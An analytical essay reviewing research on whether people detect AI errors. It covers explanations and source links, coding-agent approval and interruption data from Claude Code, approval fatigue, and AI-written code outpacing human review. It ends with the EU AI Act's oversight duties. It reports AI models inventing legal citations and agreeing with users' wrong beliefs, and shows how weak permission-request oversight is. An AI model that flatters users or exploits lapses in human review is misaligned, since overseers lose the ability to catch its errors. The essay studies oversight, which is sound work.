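Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that language models produce invented facts in the same confident prose as true ones. They mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a model had made up. Looking up the citations would have exposed the error, but reading the brief more attentively probably would not, since an invented case can have an ordinary name. A lawyer who knew that chatbots invent cases had a reason to look them up, but one who habitually checks every citation, whoever supplied it, would have done so without knowing that.

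Models also tend to agree with their users, so a wrong answer may be what the user expected. If a manager already suspects a supplier of overcharging and a chatbot wrongly confirms it, the answer will not surprise him.

Some outputs are partly right, such as a correct diagnosis with the wrong dose. Others have no agreed standard to be judged by. Someone can disagree with a chatbot's advice to leave a job, but it may never become clear whether the advice was a failure. Even when the standard is clear, the effects of an error may appear late. A programmer who accepts code with a security hole may learn of it only when someone breaks in, just as the Royal Majesty's officers learned that the ship had drifted off course only when it hit the shoal.

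### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested which features of an answer help people reject it when it is wrong. They gave 308 people eight questions each (for example, whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil), along with answers from an imaginary chatbot called Theta. Participants were not told that half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three web pages, both, or neither. Each participant saw every combination twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

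| Added to Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. This probably explains why, when Theta gave answers without explanations or links, participants agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

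Theta's accuracy was low, however, and links would compare less well with explanations if it were higher. If people agreed at the same rates with a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would answer 72 per cent of questions correctly with explanations alone, 69 per cent with links alone and 74 per cent with both. Explanations alone would lead to more correct answers than links alone once the chatbot was right more than about three-quarters of the time. A feature can therefore help people answer more questions correctly while making them worse at noticing the chatbot's errors.

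Most participants checked little, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly in 37 per cent of the cases where they opened a link, 24 per cent of the cases where they ignored the links, and about 20 per cent of the cases without links. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference between opening and ignoring links may come from how careful they already were. Even after opening a link, they accepted most of the wrong answers.

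Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes about half. Participants agreed with 69.7 per cent of the self-contradictory wrong answers, compared with 83.3 per cent of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose by chance in the generated text and affected only three questions, which may also have been easier. The result still suggests that some people noticed the contradictions, and 19 participants said they had rejected answers for this reason.

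People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people work with ChatGPT, whose first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks. Participants ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in 9 of those 13, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. When they agreed with a right answer, their confidence averaged 5.97.

A system can also state how confident it is. Kim and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, some ways of doing this, such as highlighting doubtful passages or adding words of uncertainty, helped people rely on the right answers, while others did not. A statement of doubt works much like an alarm, and a wrong answer without one is like a hazard the alarm misses. Ibrahim and colleagues think that current models can't reliably express uncertainty, so users have little reason to take a confident tone as a sign that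 an answer is correct.

### A picture of the system or a way to check the answer

An explanation could help people catch errors by showing them how the system works or by giving them something in the answer to check. Theta's explanations could help only in the second way, because they gave reasons for the answer but didn't describe how the chatbot had reached it. To spot the mistake about Brazil, participants had to compare two numbers, which they could have done just as well if they had thought the paragraph came from an encyclopedia.

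Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, interprets the experiment similarly. He thinks people can tell good answers from bad when they have a source to check or an inconsistency to notice. He also cites work in which showing people the features that influenced an AI's recommendation made them accept it more often, whether or not it was right. Explanations with examples they could reason from themselves improved their decisions. The feature displays come closer to describing the system, but they are poorly suited to noticing errors, because people can't judge whether a verdict is right just from knowing that the word "luxury" weighed heavily in it.

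In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) found that people relied on an AI system less after being taught about its weaknesses, but they did not rely on it more appropriately. The study's 234 participants had to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The system gave advice and highlighted the ten words that had influenced it most. Before the main task, some participants practised on eight reviews, correcting the highlights and saying whether the advice was right, and then saw how they had done.

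The advice was wrong in half of the practice cases, so participants may have underestimated the system. They also learned mainly that it made mistakes and little about where to look for them, much as they would have from a general warning about automation. A belief such as "it goes wrong on very short reviews" might have helped more.

The form of the output also affects how much people can check. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers work on factory data with either a dashboard or a chatbot. The chatbot reduced mental workload and saved time on the easier tasks, but neither tool led to consistently more accurate decisions. The researchers recommend combining the two, so that people can ask a question in words and inspect the data behind the reply. They did not test whether either tool helped people reject wrong answers.

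### Knowing the subject

A doctor who reads that a child should take ten times the usual dose can see the mistake without thinking about the system that wrote it. People who know a subject can also say in advance what a good result must look like. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. She can catch a case that the script gets wrong even if she can't read the code.

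Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. A model rated each user's expertise at the task from the session transcript. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4 per cent of novices' sessions ended in a success with verifiable evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 15 per cent of experts'. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

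These figures are weaker evidence about noticing errors than they appear. The model rated people as more expert partly because they corrected Claude rather than being corrected by it, so the rating itself partly measured catching errors. The problems were also already visible in the transcripts, as failed tests or annoyed users. The comparison therefore mostly shows who recovers from a known problem and provides little evidence about who finds a hidden one.

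### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

People can supervise an agent by approving each action beforehand, by watching and stepping in, or by reviewing the finished work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how users of Claude Code move between these methods as they gain experience. At the time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is the work that follows one message from the user), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

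Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but in a different way. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run can only step in by interrupting. However, an interruption does not always mean that the user has caught an error. In about 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent they stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others interrupted because they had all the help they needed or had changed their minds.

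Most objections come after the agent has stopped. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns but pushed back after roughly 46 per cent of prompts. They pushed back about as often when they left all the coding to the agent. Anthropic reports that the agent stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, but in *SWE-chat* it asked in only about 3 per cent of turns.

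People who approve an AI agent's actions one by one may catch very few errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task and did not know what the researchers were measuring. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

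The company was arguing for an automatic check to replace these requests, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Those who had already dealt with 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start. Still, 13.6 per cent would need a very large correction to count as good supervision. Another Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the problem "approval fatigue".

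Users of the real product approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposed. They may have rejected many plans because of taste, but a plan is also easier to judge than a permission request, because users can compare it with what they want done. Few people can work out what an unfamiliar command will do in the second or two before they click.

Lumbroso objects that a person who understands nothing about an output can still approve or reject it. He proposes that agents record, for each important choice, what would have led them to choose differently. An agent that kept the newer of two versions of a file might write that the older one referred to a component that no longer exists. A reviewer can check this and would have grounds to object if the component still exists. Lumbroso supports the idea mainly with episodes from his own work, which he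 offers as illustrations, not proof.

### Reviewing more code than people can read

Programmers usually review each other's proposed changes, called pull requests, by commenting on them or approving them before they are merged into a shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers over 28 months. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent.

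After ten months, the company had nearly reached its target, and each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. Over the same period, developers undid or repaired merged changes no more often than before.

The steady rate of repairs may mean that the lighter review did no harm, perhaps because automated reviewers caught what people would have caught. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a fault in it, so the rate would look just as steady if people had become worse at noticing faults, or if the faults took a year to show. He and colleagues also caution that the company was unusually favourable to AI tools, so results may differ elsewhere.

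### What supervision logs leave out

Users may behave this way without having changed their beliefs about the agent. Anthropic suggests that the gradual rise in automatic approval reflects "a steady accumulation of trust", and a user might have come to believe that the agent seldom does damage. But she might also have grown tired of clicking, moved to a project where mistakes do little harm, or set up tests that catch most errors, whoever makes them. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been readier to let it run from the beginning. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

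Approval rates are also hard to interpret. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent of commands, and so does someone who refuses one in a thousand at random. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes better evidence that human approval is real, including how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch planted errors that the system blocks before they can do harm.

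Researchers can plant errors to learn who notices them, but this doesn't reveal what those people believed beforehand. Two programmers may both refuse a command that deletes a database, one because she has come to expect reckless commands from this agent and the other because he never lets anyone delete a database. Researchers could distinguish these reasons by asking both programmers, at a few randomly chosen approval requests, how likely the agent's next command is to be harmful. Small bets could similarly reveal what operators believe about an alarm's silence.

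### Relying on a good record

If people catch so few errors, perhaps they should rely on the system's track record instead of judging each output. The philosopher Alex John London defended a view like this for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it worked. By the same reasoning, a hospital may use a diagnostic system that nobody can explain if careful tests show it is more accurate than the alternatives.

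In a hypothetical example, a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong. A doctor who checks its readings would correct 10 of the 20 errors, but she would also overrule 3 per cent of the 980 correct readings, or about 29. The patients as a group would do better if she always followed the system.

The usual reply is that a record of 980 correct readings in 1,000 doesn't identify the 20 wrong ones. Following the system is still the doctor's best policy until she gets better at telling the cases apart, but the reply does show that she isn't monitoring it. Raees and Papangelis don't count such compliance as appropriate reliance, however often it leads to the right answer. To notice an exception, the doctor needs information about the particular scan, such as a shadow missing from the reading.

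A record can also mislead if the cases change. A system's accuracy on a prepared set of tests is an unreliable guide when users bring it unfamiliar kinds of data, as He, Bharos and Gadiraju note. For example, the old figure may no longer apply after a hospital buys a new scanner. Errors count against a system only if somebody catches them. Medical researchers can follow up patients to learn who was really ill, but a company that measures its coding agent by the changes its developers undo will count a faulty change as correct whenever they miss the fault.

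### Trust as relying with less monitoring

On some philosophical accounts, trusting an AI system simply means relying on it while monitoring it less. Andrea Ferrario and Michele Loi call this "trust as anti-monitoring" in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022). In the case they treat as central, the user also justifiably believes that the system is trustworthy, and this belief helps cause them to rely on it without monitoring it. The unquestioning attitude that Nguyen describes also reduces monitoring, but it doesn't require such a belief.

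The account fits the reason people use such systems, since a doctor who rereads every scan from the beginning saves no time. A failure would contradict the belief that a system is trustworthy, but on this account the main effect of that belief is that the user stops looking for failures. Someone could therefore fully meet the belief requirement and be less likely to notice a failure as a result.

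Claude Code's experienced users are a difficult case for the account. They approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, so it is unclear whether they trusted it more or less. A defender of the account can say that they had come to trust the agent with single commands but not with the direction of the work. That seems right, but it means the account has to define trust by what people have stopped checking rather than by how much they monitor overall.

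Whether people notice errors also depends on what they can still check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that users of 5 of the 30 agents it covers can't easily step in once the agent has started work. Someone who stops approving each step one of those agents takes can't make up for it by watching more closely, and can only examine the finished work.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

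Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to monitor its operation, including for anomalies. It must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, overrule that output and stop the system.

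These duties have not yet taken effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

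Article 14 asks that people understand the system and be able to monitor it, but it does not say how far detecting failures depends on understanding. One of its stricter rules does not call for any belief about the system. Where a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They can compare a face with a photograph without having any opinion about how often the system is wrong.

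The drafters had good reasons to ask for understanding even if the belief requirement is false. Overseers have to decide whether to use a system for a given case, what a score of 0.7 means and when to stop using the system. Some failures also can't be seen in any single output. If a hiring tool marks down applicants who have taken time off to care for children, each rejection may look reasonable. An overseer who knows that the tool learned from past hiring decisions could suspect this and compare these applicants with the others. A routine audit could find it too, but only if someone had thought to include that comparison.

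The duty to be aware of automation bias requires a belief about people, including oneself, rather than about the system. This awareness seems unlikely to help much on its own, because Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

A provider could formally satisfy much of Article 14 of the EU AI Act with clear manuals and a course on the system's limits. An overseer might then pass an exam on those limits and still approve a planted error, like the Swedish drivers who were taught their car's limits but still waited for it to steer. A colleague who had skipped the course but knew the subject well might catch the error. Regulators who want to know whether overseers can detect failures will learn more by planting errors than by asking overseers what they understand.
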